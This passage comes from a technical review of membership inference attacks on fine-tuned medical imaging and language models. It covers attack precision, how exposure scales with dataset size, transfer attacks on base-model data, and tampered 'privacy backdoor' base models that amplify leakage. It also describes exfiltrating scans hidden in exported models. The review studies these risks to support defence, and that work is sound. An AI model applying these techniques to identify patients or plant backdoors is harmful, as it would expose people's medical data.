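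3. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 22/0.1, or about 220. That gives a precision of 96% at a 10% prior. At a 1% prior, the odds go from 1 to 99 to about 2.2 to 1, which is 69%.

The same steps give the other rows of this table. The last column applies the full correction for overlapping training sets, which multiplies the distance between the curves by √0.5.

| Attack AUC for one patient | Precision at a 10% prior | Precision at a 1% prior | Precision at a 1% prior, fully corrected |
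|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 76% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 69% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 85% | 69% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 83% |

An AUC of 0.95 is enough for a reliable answer if the attacker already had good reason to suspect membership. If the attacker initially put the chance of membership at 1%, nearly one in three positive results would be a false alarm before any correction, even with "near-perfect attack success."

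The full correction may be too severe. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* compares it with a reference in which training sets came from a much larger population. For a model fine-tuned on digital pathology images, the corrected value closely matched the reference. For a table of census data, the corrected value tended to be too low, and a version that separates the effect of the overlap from other randomness did better.

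The assumption of equal widths matters more. If the centres stay the same distance apart but the "out" curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the "in" curve 1.32, the AUC is still 0.95, but a threshold at a 0.1% false positive rate now catches about 72% of the models trained on the patient. If the widths are swapped, even the best possible test catches fewer than 2% at that rate. An audit that reports only AUCs can't distinguish these two patients, though one is in far more danger. Knolle and colleagues estimated both widths for every record, so they could calculate each patient's true positive rate from the results they already have.

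The calculation also gives the attacker a separate threshold for each patient. Many evaluations apply one threshold to everybody, and *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* proves that the resulting false positive rate is only an average of the individual rates. An attacker who believes the rate is 0.1% may be using a test that flags a few non-members often and the rest almost never. The attacker can correct this by subtracting the centre of each patient's "out" curve from that patient's score and dividing by the curve's width before applying the common threshold. This needs reference models trained without the patient, but none trained with them.

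### How much skill and money an attack takes

In the re-test, training the 256 models for a full LiRA attack on CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours, at around seven minutes per model, and the queries and analysis added 15% to 17%. Attackers who borrow reference models from another dataset, as Knolle and colleagues did, avoid that training time and do better with RMIA than with LiRA. With two such models, Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured an AUC up to 25% higher for RMIA.

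Lack of expertise also used to be a barrier. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) tested whether AI agents could audit the security of a clinical model without human help. Each agent received a trained model, a patient dataset and written instructions, and had at most 40 turns at a command line. It had to program four tests, including a membership inference attack with four reference models, and combine the results into a score.

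Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, while GPT-4o completed 11. The 18 runs cost about $12 with Claude and $8 with GPT-4.1. Claude took roughly 25 minutes to audit six models once each. More capable agents have appeared since, so a lack of programming skill is unlikely to stop anyone now.

However, the agents had advantages that an outsider lacks. Their instructions outlined each algorithm, and the dataset let them check their guesses against the true list of members. The models were small and worked on tables of 30 or eight measurements per patient, not on images. The agents implemented the attack correctly, but it hardly worked. The scores that Eniolade lists for the reference solution imply an accuracy of at most about 52% on an equal mix of members and non-members, where random guessing would average 50%.

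An agent can write the code for LiRA or RMIA, but it can't supply the patient's scan, similar scans with reliable labels, or a group of people known to have been left out of the training set. Without that group, the attacker can't check the false positive rate, however cheap computing becomes.

### An experiment that could settle it

Most of the material for a decisive test already exists. Researchers could attack each of the 200 CheXpert models from the audit as an outsider would, with the PadChest model as the only reference and a threshold fixed in advance on X-rays from a third hospital. The models' members and non-members all come from one hospital, so differences in hospital style can't reveal membership.

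The researchers would need to select the most exposed patients using 100 of the models and test the attack on the other 100, so that lucky scores in the selection don't inflate the result. The top 1% of CheXpert patients is about 645 people. Each would be a non-member for around 50 of the test models, giving about 32,000 chances for a false alarm. If the actual false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about 32 false alarms would occur, enough for a rough measurement. The researchers should also report precision over everyone the attack flags, since a real attacker doesn't know in advance who is exposed.

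They could then repeat the test against models with stronger safeguards and a pretrained base, and again with more reference models. If one downloaded model is enough to identify the exposed patients with 95% precision at a 10% prior, the objections about cost and reliability mostly don't apply to those patients. If the attack succeeds only with a couple of hundred reference models trained on similar X-rays, the main danger is from well-equipped attackers who already have a large collection of scans.

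## What fine-tuning on a small hospital dataset exposes

Hospitals usually adapt a shared model because they have few scans of their own. In a small dataset, each patient has more influence on the parameters the hospital trains, which should make the patient easier to detect. But the base model has already learned most of what it needs from other people's scans, so it needs only brief training at the hospital, which should make the patient harder to detect. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, so their results can look contradictory.

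### Three questions about a reused model

Once a second institution has fine-tuned a base model, an attacker can query either model and ask about either institution's data. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, were the first to test the combinations systematically. Nobody can learn about the local data from the base model, because it never trained on them. That leaves three attacks:

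| Model the attacker queries | Data the attacker asks about | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The base model's training data | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned model | The base model's training data | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned model | The local data | 0.95 to 0.998 |

The base model was a small network trained on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs in about 100 categories. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-100, on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and on PubFig83, which has 100 face photographs of each of 83 public figures. They used the older kind of attack, a classifier trained on the outputs of one reference model. The attack reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98 on the fine-tuning data even when the reference model and the target had different architectures.

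The attack on the local data worked best on the faces, with an AUC of 0.998. It found 97.5% of the members, and about one in nine of the photographs it flagged was a non-member. A classifier that sorts faces into 83 named people already reveals their identities, so the attack added only the information about which of their photographs the developer had used.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Zou and colleagues set aside half of each collection for the attacker and part of the rest for testing, so the face model trained on fewer than 50 photographs of each person. It went through them 50 times and had ample opportunity to fit each one. The paper describes no particular safeguards against overfitting, and it reports neither the models' accuracy on new images nor the attack's success at a low false positive rate. The AUC near 0.5 for the base model's data comes from the same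 attack on the same small models.

### Why a large class hides its members

Tobaben and colleagues studied how exposure depends on S, the number of training examples in each class. They began with a simplified version of fine-tuning in which a frozen base model turns each scan into an embedding. The classifier stores only the average embedding of each class's training scans, and it scores a new scan by how closely its embedding matches each average.

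An attacker who knows one patient's scan can compare its score with the scores to expect with and without it:

1. If the scan was in the training set, it makes up 1/S of its class average. Its own score is therefore higher by an amount proportional to 1/S.
2. The score also depends on which other scans were in the class, and the attacker doesn't know that. The average of S random scans varies with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√S.
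3. The distance between the "in" and "out" curves, measured in standard deviations, is the first quantity divided by the second, so it is proportional to 1/√S.

The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. When the curves overlap heavily, the advantage is roughly proportional to the distance between them, which gives a power law:

log(TPR − FPR) = −β_S log S − β_0

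In the simplified model, β_S is ½, so the advantage halves when S quadruples. The constant β_0 depends on the chosen false positive rate and on how much the scan differs from the rest of its class.

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on 50 scans per class and a large centre fine-tunes the same model on 5,000. If the attacker's advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) shrinks with the square root of the number of scans per class, it is ten times smaller at the centre. An attack that catches 1.1% of the clinic's patients at a false positive rate of 0.1% has an advantage of one percentage point. At the centre, the advantage is a tenth of a point, so the attack catches 0.2% of patients at the same false positive rate. If 10% of the people tested were in the training data, a flag would be right about 55% of the time at the clinic and 18% of the time at the centre.

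The tenfold rule is an approximation for patients who are already hard to detect. In the simplified model, a larger dataset protects a very exposed patient much more. If the two curves are three standard deviations apart at the clinic, LiRA detects the patient in 46% of the models trained on their scan. At the centre, the curves are 0.3 standard deviations apart, and the detection rate drops to about 0.26%.

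### The law on real networks

Tobaben and colleagues then attacked real networks with LiRA and RMIA, using 256 reference models. The datasets included satellite images, photographs of pets, and PatchCamelyon, which contains small patches from microscope images of lymph nodes, labelled for whether they contain tumour. In the main experiments, they retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer pretrained on everyday photographs, tuning the settings for each dataset.

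At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the power law, based on the number of examples per class and the number of classes, explained 93% of the variation in the logarithm of LiRA's advantage. It also made good predictions for a different pretrained network, and for one fine-tuned with FiLM adapters, which are small trainable layers placed throughout a frozen network. Exposure tended to rise with the number of classes, though less regularly than it fell with the number of examples per class.

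The measured slope was close to the theoretical ½ at a false positive rate of 10%, but the published estimates for 0.1% imply a steeper slope of about 0.64. With that slope, the difference between the clinic and the centre would be closer to twentyfold than tenfold.

The theory held less well for single images. When the researchers measured the attack's success on each PatchCamelyon image separately, the slopes at high quantiles of exposure were between 0.48 and 0.57, as the simplified model predicts, but the slope for the most exposed image was only 0.27. For that image, 100 times as much data would reduce the attacker's advantage by a factor of about 3.5, and halving the advantage would take 13 times as much data instead of four.

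Tobaben and colleagues used the limits set by differential privacy to estimate how much data would be enough. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit, set by a number ε, on how much any one record can change the trained model. A smaller ε protects more. At a false positive rate of 10%, an ε of 1 means no attack can identify more than about 27% of members. The table shows how many examples per class an ordinary fine-tuned model with two classes would need to keep LiRA within that limit.

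| ε | Highest true positive rate allowed at a 10% false positive rate | Examples per class needed, average record | Examples per class needed, most exposed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 160 | 7 million |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1,100 | 260 million |
| 0.25 | 13% | 5,400 | 5.5 billion |

Protecting the average record takes much more data if the attacker accepts few false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the estimate for an ε of 1 is 19,000 examples per class, and for an ε of 0.25 it is 320,000, more than all the X-rays in CheXpert.

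The figures for the most exposed record are extrapolated far beyond any dataset in the study, using the slope of 0.27. With 32,768 or more examples per class, the slope was steeper, at about 0.35. Using that slope from there on would reduce the 7 million to very roughly 2 million, which is still out of reach for a hospital. Collecting more scans can therefore protect the typical patient but is not a realistic way to protect the most exposed one.

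The protection also depends on the attacker not knowing the other scans in the class, because in the simplified model those unknown scans are the only reason the score varies. An attacker who knew all of them could calculate exactly what the score would be if the patient were not in the dataset, and could detect the patient however large the class was.

In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which the attacker has the model's parameters and every training record except the one in question. Against models fine-tuned on PatchCamelyon, this attack became more successful at large numbers of examples per class, while the black-box attacks kept getting weaker. It is realistic to assume that an attacker has the parameters of a model that a hospital releases for download, but not that they have all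 the other training records, except perhaps if they are an insider who helped assemble the data.

### The same data from two starting points

In the study by Zou and colleagues, the AUCs were higher for the fine-tuned models than for the base model, which had started from random parameters. The models trained on different data, so this does not show that fine-tuning is riskier. To isolate the effect of the starting point, an experiment has to train on the same data from both random and pretrained parameters.

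In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests on three image collections, starting from a pretrained base made LiRA weaker and the model more accurate. On traffic signs, the share of members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 0.27% with the original setup to 0.11% with safeguards and a pretrained base, which is almost no better than guessing. Accuracy on new images rose from 98.7% to 98.9%.

Besides their starting point, the fine-tuned models had a different architecture, stronger safeguards and only five passes through the data, while the others trained for up to 100. The architecture probably matters little, because the researchers also fine-tuned a ResNet-18, the architecture they had trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and it resisted LiRA about as well. The short training is part of how fine-tuning protects against membership inference, since the model has less opportunity to fit individual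 images.

Tobaben and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, with published results for networks trained from scratch showing more exposure than their power law predicted. They suggest the reason is that such a network learns all its parameters from the sensitive data, but add that the earlier attack was also stronger because it queried altered copies of each image. Bai and colleagues ran LiRA on a single architecture, both trained from scratch and fine-tuned, and found that the attack behaved differently. They limited the comparison to CIFAR-10 because training from scratch takes so much compute.

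The power law gives an estimate of how few scans would cancel the benefit of a pretrained base. In the CIFAR-10 re-test, where models trained on about 2,500 images per class, the pretrained base reduced the attacker's advantage about sixfold. With a slope between 0.5 and 0.64, a fine-tuned model would lose that benefit if it had only about 65 to 150 images per class. A clinic that fine-tunes on 50 scans per class could therefore expose its patients about as much as a developer who trains from scratch on thousands per class. This estimate is rough because it applies a law from one set of experiments to the results of another.

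Fine-tuning is thus safer than training from scratch on the same scans, but the hospitals that fine-tune often have the fewest scans. A clinic with 50 scans per class would still do better to start from a base model, because training from scratch would probably expose its patients more and give it a worse classifier.

### Which layers the hospital retrains

Zou and colleagues found that freezing more of the network's five blocks steadily weakened attacks, which suggests that a hospital could protect patients by retraining only the last layers. Bai and colleagues later found less clear support for this when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 by retraining the last layer, adding FiLM adapters, or retraining everything. The strongest attacks did about equally well against all three methods at each of the four dataset sizes tested. Bai and colleagues advise developers to choose among the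 methods on accuracy alone.

Differences in pretraining and in how the training settings were chosen could explain why the two studies disagree. Zou and colleagues pretrained their base on a few thousand photographs, so its features were probably poor and the inner layers had much to learn from the local data. The base in the newer study was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has over 14 million images, and the researchers chose the training settings by systematic search.

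Freezing the base model doesn't always protect patients either. In Askari and Golnari's tests, a larger classifier on top of a frozen base exposed far more patients, unless training stopped early. When a hospital freezes its base model, classifier size and training length may predict exposure better than the number of frozen layers.

### Rare findings in a large dataset

The S in the power law is the number of examples per class, so patients in a large archive may still be exposed if their class is small. A centre with 100,000 chest X-rays may have only 50 that show a rare condition. Those 50 patients could be nearly as exposed as the patients of the small clinic, while the thousands with normal X-rays are much better protected.

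The re-test by Jebreel and Sánchez gives some support for this. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes. With the safeguards and a pretrained base, LiRA identified nearly five times as large a share of members on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is also harder to learn and has more labels, so having fewer images per class may not be the only reason.

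That comparison is between datasets with classes of equal size. Tobaben and colleagues and Bai and colleagues also used equal classes, which are rare in hospital data. Other studies, three of which Tobaben and colleagues cite, have found that the smaller classes within a dataset tend to be more vulnerable. But nobody seems to have measured the slope of the law for a rare disease alongside common ones.

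The group that matters for a scan's exposure may not be the scans that share its label. The mammography models that Knolle and colleagues audited predicted breast density, yet mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were heavily over-represented among the most exposed records. Even in a density grade with tens of thousands of images, a suspicious mammogram may have few close neighbours. In the simplified model too, exposure depends on how far a scan's embedding lies from its class average as well as on S. Merging two rare diagnoses into one label would therefore increase S without making the scans more alike, and might do little to protect the patients.

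### A pretrained transformer on skin photographs

In the patient-level audit, a vision transformer pretrained on more than 14 million everyday photographs exposed about a tenth of the skin images, far more than the residual networks did. This result appears to contradict the evidence that pretraining protects against membership inference.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the transformer was also much larger and the biggest jump in exposure came with larger images. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train the transformer twice on the same skin images at the same resolution, once from the pretrained parameters and once from random ones. Knolle and colleagues do not report such a test.

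The result is also hard to reconcile with the power law. Each skin model was trained on an average of about 2,750 images per class. For two classes of that size, the fitted law predicts that LiRA would catch roughly 0.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If a tenth of the images had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more, and each image's two curves were equally wide, the actual rate was at least 2%. The law was fitted mostly to networks with a retrained last layer and settings tuned to the dataset, whereas Knolle and colleagues did not tune the skin transformer's settings separately. A hospital that fine-tunes a large model with poorly chosen settings could be well outside the range in which the law holds.

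### Few tests on medical models

Researchers have published few membership inference tests on fine-tuned medical imaging models. The PatchCamelyon experiments and the skin transformer both started from models pretrained on everyday photographs. Askari and Golnari used medical base models but trained only small classifiers on frozen embeddings. No published study appears to have fine-tuned all the layers of a chest X-ray model on a second hospital's scans, as a hospital would, and then attacked the result to find that hospital's patients.

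The research gap is wider for lightweight fine-tuning. The most popular method, LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), freezes each chosen table of parameters W and adds the product of two much smaller tables, so the layer uses W + AB. Training changes only A and B. For a table of 768 by 768 numbers, A and B with a rank of 8 have 12,288 numbers together, about 2% of the original. No published study seems to have tested whether training so few parameters limits how much a medical image classifier memorizes about individual patients.

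Tests on language models suggest caution. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models with LoRA, using conservative settings to avoid overfitting, and attacked them in 15 ways. Against Llama-2, the best attacks reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, with the highest on a set of medical questions. The attacker had the full parameters, which is more than a hospital's web service would expose.

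Attacks became stronger when Ran and colleagues used the public base model as the reference, and other reference models worked less well. The base model is a convenient comparison because it differs from the fine-tuned model only in the effect of the local data. Anyone who uses a LoRA file also needs the base model, so the documentation usually names it.

A hospital that fine-tunes a public X-ray model would give an attacker the same advantage. If both models are trained to predict the same findings, the attacker can submit the patient's scan to each and see how much the hospital's training raised the model's confidence. If the hospital replaced the last layer to predict something new, the attacker would first have to train a matching last layer on similar scans. It is unknown how much this would help against an image classifier.

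The closest test on patient records found little leakage. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' health records. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data with 10,000 held-out pairs. The attack AUC was 0.54, and at a false positive rate of 1% the attack identified 1.5% of members. If 10% of the pairs an attacker tested were members, a pair flagged at that threshold would have only about a 14% chance of being one. Rewording the questions and answers made no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text.

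That result probably understates what a better attack could do. Nemecek and colleagues had the model from before fine-tuning but did not use it as a reference in the attacks they report. They also averaged over question-and-answer pairs instead of scoring each patient, so they could have missed a few highly exposed people.

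## Whether reused models expose the first hospital's patients or carry tampering

Suppose hospital A trains a chest X-ray model on its patients, and clinic B fine-tunes a copy on its own. The model that B's doctors use now carries traces of both groups. Who can test for whose patients depends on which model they can reach:

| Person | Can test for hospital A's patients | Can test for clinic B's patients |
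|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if A publishes the base model | Yes, with the base model | No |
| Staff at clinic B | Yes, with their copy of the base model | They already have the records |
| Users of B's fine-tuned model | Only through the fine-tuned model | Yes |
| Staff at hospital A | They already have the records | Yes, if they can query B's model |

Hospital A's staff are better placed to run this kind of attack than B's ordinary users because they have the base model from before B's training. Ran and colleagues found that the base model is the best reference for such an attack on language models.

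If A publishes its model, an attacker interested in A's patients can attack that model directly. The indirect route through B matters when A's model is private, for instance when a vendor lets clinics fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. B's model may then be the only one outsiders can query. In 2020 Zou and colleagues found that indirect attacks did little better than guessing, which suggested that fine-tuning erases traces of the base data.

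### Traces that survive fine-tuning

Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed with a new attack, in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, that traces of the first hospital's patients can survive fine-tuning. LiRA and RMIA rely on the model's confidence in the correct label, but a fine-tuned model may not have that label. For example, if hospital A's patient had a fracture and hospital B's model only detects tuberculosis, the model gives no score for fractures.

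Abascal and colleagues used all of the model's outputs instead. In one example, they fine-tuned models to recognize objects and animals that did not include dugongs, a type of sea mammal. If the base model had trained on a particular photograph of a dugong, the fine-tuned model was more confident that the photograph showed an elephant or a platypus, but its confidence in "scissors" hardly changed.

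The attack, called TMI (Transfer Membership Inference), has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many base models, each on a random half of a dataset like A's, and fine-tunes each one on data like B's.
2. They submit the image to all the fine-tuned models, in several slightly altered versions, and record the confidence in every label.
3. They train a small classifier, for this image alone, to tell the outputs of models whose base trained on the image from the outputs of the others.
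4. They submit the image to the target model and run the small classifier on its outputs.

Abascal and colleagues attacked 128 target models for each combination of base data and fine-tuning data, with 128 reference models each time. The base data were either CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. The table shows what share of the base model's training images they identified through the fine-tuned model. The last column gives the precision, calculated from these rates with the usual formula.

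| Base data | Fine-tuning task | Parameters retrained | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | Precision at a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | The same kinds of object, in broader categories | Last layer | 5.7% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 2.0% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1.1% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Breeds of cat and dog | All | 0.5% | 36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech101 | Last layer | 20.7% | 96% |
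| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech101 | 96% | 7.7% | 90% |

For comparison, LiRA identified 15.6% of the CIFAR-100 members and 37.2% of the Tiny ImageNet members when it queried the base models directly. Fine-tuning therefore hid much of the membership information, but in most of these tests it left enough for an attacker to use.

Zou and colleagues probably missed these traces because their older attack applied the same classifier to every image, which makes it hard to find a trace that raises the score for "elephant" on one image and for a different label on the next. Abascal and colleagues also tried a version of LiRA that used only the fine-tuned model's most confident label. With the last layer retrained, it caught between 0.3% and 1.4% of members, far fewer than TMI.

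The older result still holds in one case. When Abascal and colleagues retrained every layer for 20 passes on the cat and dog photographs, which have little in common with CIFAR-100, TMI's AUC was only 0.55.

### Why similar tasks preserve more

Abascal and colleagues explain the effect of similarity with a simplified model. Suppose the "model" is just an average of patients' measurements, and that clinic B combines A's average with its own:

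released average = α × (A's average) + (1 − α) × (B's average)

Let A have n patients, B have m patients, and each record contain d measurements. The attacker scores a record by how closely it matches the released average. The centres of the "in" and "out" curves are then αd/n apart, and the "out" curve has a standard deviation of

√(d × (α²/n + (1 − α)²/m))

A smaller α brings the curves closer together because it gives A's patients less weight. B's patients also add noise through the term (1 − α)²/m, which is larger for a small clinic.

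B will choose the α that gives the most accurate results for its own patients, and that α will be higher the more alike the two populations are. In one of the paper's examples, doubling the difference between the populations lowered the best α from 0.77 to 0.51, and the attack AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.78. A base model is therefore likely to reveal the most about its patients when it is reused on a similar population, which is also when it is most useful. For example, a chest X-ray model should keep more traces of its original patients if another chest clinic adapts it than if a skin clinic does.

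No published study appears to have run this attack on medical scans. A clinic's model could be harder to attack than these image models, which all had at least ten labels. A model that detects only tuberculosis, for example, returns a single number, which gives the attacker much less information.

The attack also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train 128 base models and fine-tune each one. The attacker must also know the target's architecture and training method. In a test on text that took less computation, Abascal and colleagues trained no base models and instead fine-tuned copies of a public language model, Transformer-XL, to sort encyclopedia entries by topic. With 64 copies, the attack identified 3.4% of the base model's training passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and with 16 copies it identified 2.6%. However, this version needs passages that the attacker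 already knows to be in or out of the base model's training data.

### Protection that stops at the clinic

A clinic might fine-tune with differential privacy, as Abascal and colleagues did, with strict settings, when they retrained the last layer. In the test with broader categories, the share of the base model's members that TMI identified fell from 5.7% to 3.2% with an ε of 1, and to 3.3% with an ε of 0.5. With CIFAR-10 as the fine-tuning data, it stayed at about 2%. Differential privacy here covers only the clinic's own training, which starts after the base model has already memorized the first hospital's patients.

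Some patients may be in both datasets. For example, a clinic might refer a patient to hospital A with an X-ray that both later train on. Differential privacy with an ε of 0.5 limits an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% to catching at most e^0.5 × 0.1%, or about 0.16%, of the clinic's patients. Abascal and colleagues put about 1,000 images in both the base data and the fine-tuning data. TMI caught 2.5% of them at an ε of 0.5 and 4.2% at an ε of 1, where the limit is 0.27%.

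The clinic's privacy guarantee is still mathematically correct, because it covers only what the clinic's training reveals. But a patient in both datasets would be about 16 times as easy to detect as they would expect from the clinic's ε.

Both institutions may be unable to measure the whole risk. Auditing the fine-tuned model for A's patients requires A's list of training patients and access to B's model. B doesn't have the list, and A may not have access. If B downloaded A's model from a public site, A may not even know that B's version exists. Only A can reliably protect its own patients, and it has to do so before it shares the model.

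### Eight released vision-language models

In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) tested eight public vision-language models, five medical and three general-purpose, on three collections of chest X-rays. These models learn to match images with text, so a hospital can use one to compare an X-ray with written descriptions of diseases.

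The experiment tested whether an attacker with a hospital's de-identified X-rays could match each one to its radiologist's report, using reports obtained separately from the same population. It did not test for membership. The best model, MedSigLIP, ranked the correct report first for only 0.40% of X-rays when choosing among 24,587 studies. But an attacker can first discard reports that don't match the patient's sex, age band and type of view, then keep only the 100 matches in which the top report has the clearest lead. About 68% of these were correct, compared with 25% when selecting by those details alone and 2% when using the model alone.

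That figure depends on a fairly small pool of reports. It dropped to 37% when the attacker had to search all 123,100 studies in the collection. As with membership inference, a low average is a poor guide to how well an attacker could do by acting only on the clearest cases.

In an experiment directly relevant to reuse, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues took BioViL-T, a public chest X-ray model, froze its main layers and fine-tuned the layers on top with MIMIC-CXR data. On held-out MIMIC-CXR patients, 22% of the 100 clearest matches were correct with the public model. This rose to 63% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47% after fine-tuning with differential privacy. The researchers also chose the final model differently in the private and ordinary runs, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of differential privacy.

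The guarantee does not rule out such matches, because it limits the influence of a single training image and the attacker was matching other patients' images. It also does not extend to whole patients. The ε was 1.99 for one image, but the standard calculation gives about 247 for a patient with 124 images, which is effectively no protection. The calculation also did not cover the data used to train the frozen layers.

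BioViL-T and MedSigLIP both used MIMIC-CXR in their original training. Public descriptions are not detailed enough to check exactly which records every model trained on, so the researchers could not tell whether a model matched an X-ray to its report because it had memorized the pair or had learned to read X-rays well. A clinic that downloads one of these models has the same difficulty finding out whose scans it was trained on.

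### Several versions of one model

Hospitals update their models as new scans arrive, and comparing a new version with the old one can reveal something about the patients added in between. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of 1,000 patients as 60.00 and, after adding one patient, publishes 60.03. Anyone with both averages can subtract the old total (1,000 × 60.00) from the new one (1,001 × 60.03) and find that the new patient is about 90.

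In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) found an effect in neural networks similar to the one for averages. They scored each record against the old model and the new one and combined the two scores. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, this raised the attack's accuracy from 52% to 79%, where guessing would give 50%. The attack worked better when the new data differed more from the old. This may often be the case in hospitals, since a new scanner or a new disease is a common reason to update a model.

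For updates with few new records, retraining on the old and new data together leaked less than training only on the new data, but for larger updates it leaked more.

An attacker with several versions of a model can also try to work out which update added a record. If a hospital updates its model every year, this could reveal when the patient had the scan. If a patient withdraws consent and the hospital retrains without their scans, an attacker can compare the two versions to try to infer that the patient was in the original training data. Jagielski and colleagues cite an earlier attack that did this, and their own method outperformed it. Deleting the old version doesn't prevent the comparison if others have already downloaded it.

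These tests used pictures, shopping records and film reviews, so the size of the effect for scans is unknown. But an attacker could already compare TorchXRayVision's single-hospital models with its combined ones.

### Tampered base models

The base models discussed so far had not been tampered with. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when someone alters a base model before a clinic downloads it. The altered model works almost normally, but fine-tuning it on certain records leaves a much stronger trace of those records than usual. The attacker then queries the clinic's finished model like any other user.

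The table shows the share of members that Wen and colleagues identified at a 1% false positive rate. The photograph tests used CLIP, a general vision-language model.

| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning method | Ordinary base model | Tampered base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | All layers | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | All layers | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | All layers | 18.8% | 50.3% |
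| ImageNet photographs | Last layer only | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Text with personal details | All layers | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Text with personal details | LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Text with personal details | LoRA at 8-bit precision | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Text with personal details | LoRA at 4-bit precision | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Clinical notes with invented patients | All layers | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Retraining fewer parameters limited the damage from tampering, and LoRA with low-precision arithmetic limited it most. Still, when the victim retrained only the last layer, tampering raised the share of training-set members the attack identified more than thirteenfold. Bai and colleagues advised developers to choose a fine-tuning method on accuracy alone, but they tested only base models that had not been tampered with.

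A clinic would be unlikely to notice the tampering from the model's performance. On ImageNet, the model fine-tuned from the tampered base was 74.8% accurate, compared with 75.0% for the one fine-tuned from the ordinary base. With the clinical notes, the tampered version fitted held-out text slightly better. Retraining only the last layer made the tampering easier to notice, because accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

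The clinical test is the closest of these to medicine, but it probably exaggerates the danger. Wen and colleagues added 150 short records to real hospital notes, each linking an invented name to a rare disease. The records followed similar patterns, which the researchers think makes them easier to memorize. The attacker also had to choose the target records before tampering with the model. This limits the attack less than it seems to, because in the test on personal details it also caught 66% of similar records that the attacker had not targeted.

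A separate paper with the same main title, Feng and Tramèr's *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), went further. Their tampered models let an attacker with query access tell with 100% accuracy whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data. An attacker who had the finished model's parameters could also recover some of the fine-tuning images. Those recovered from a vision transformer were greyscale but recognizable. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered images only from a much simpler network. In the transformer experiments, they assumed that the victim retrains every layer, and they reported only runs in which the model stayed useful.

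Tampering also makes weak differential privacy riskier for clinics. An ε of 8 does not rule out an attack that identifies more than 99.9% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Developers accept such values because real attacks usually achieve far less. Abascal and colleagues, for example, note that LiRA does no better than guessing against ordinary models trained with an ε of 8. But Feng and Tramèr measured leakage close to the theoretical maximum in models fine-tuned from a tampered base. Such a large ε is therefore reasonable only if the clinic trusts the source of the base model.

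Tampering can also expose the first hospital. In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) considered a researcher who may train models inside a hospital's secure data store but may not take out any scans. In experiments on public CT and MRI collections, this researcher could hide compressed scans in a working model and recover them after the hospital approved the model's export. Adding noise to the parameters before export helped, but an attacker could adapt by stealing fewer images. Li and colleagues suggest that the hospital itself fine-tune the model before releasing it.

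All three studies were laboratory experiments, and none reports a real case in medicine. Researchers are still extending the idea, for example to jointly trained language models in *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026). Knolle and colleagues excluded attackers who can change a model's architecture from their audit. The attack by Wen and colleagues doesn't change the architecture and only requires a clinic to download the tampered model. The attacker may easily find that clinic, since developers often name the base model when they release a fine-tuned one, as *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) points out.

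Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so altering the file changes the code. A clinic that gets a well-known X-ray model from a third party could then check that its copy's code matches the published one. This would catch an altered copy, but not tampering by the original publisher.

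## What a confirmed membership reveals about a person

If an attacker already has a man's chest X-ray, a successful membership inference attack reveals only that a particular model was trained on it. That fact can suggest that he has a disease, or show where and when he received care. If the X-ray came without a name, confirmed membership can also link it to a hospital's other records.

### From membership to a diagnosis

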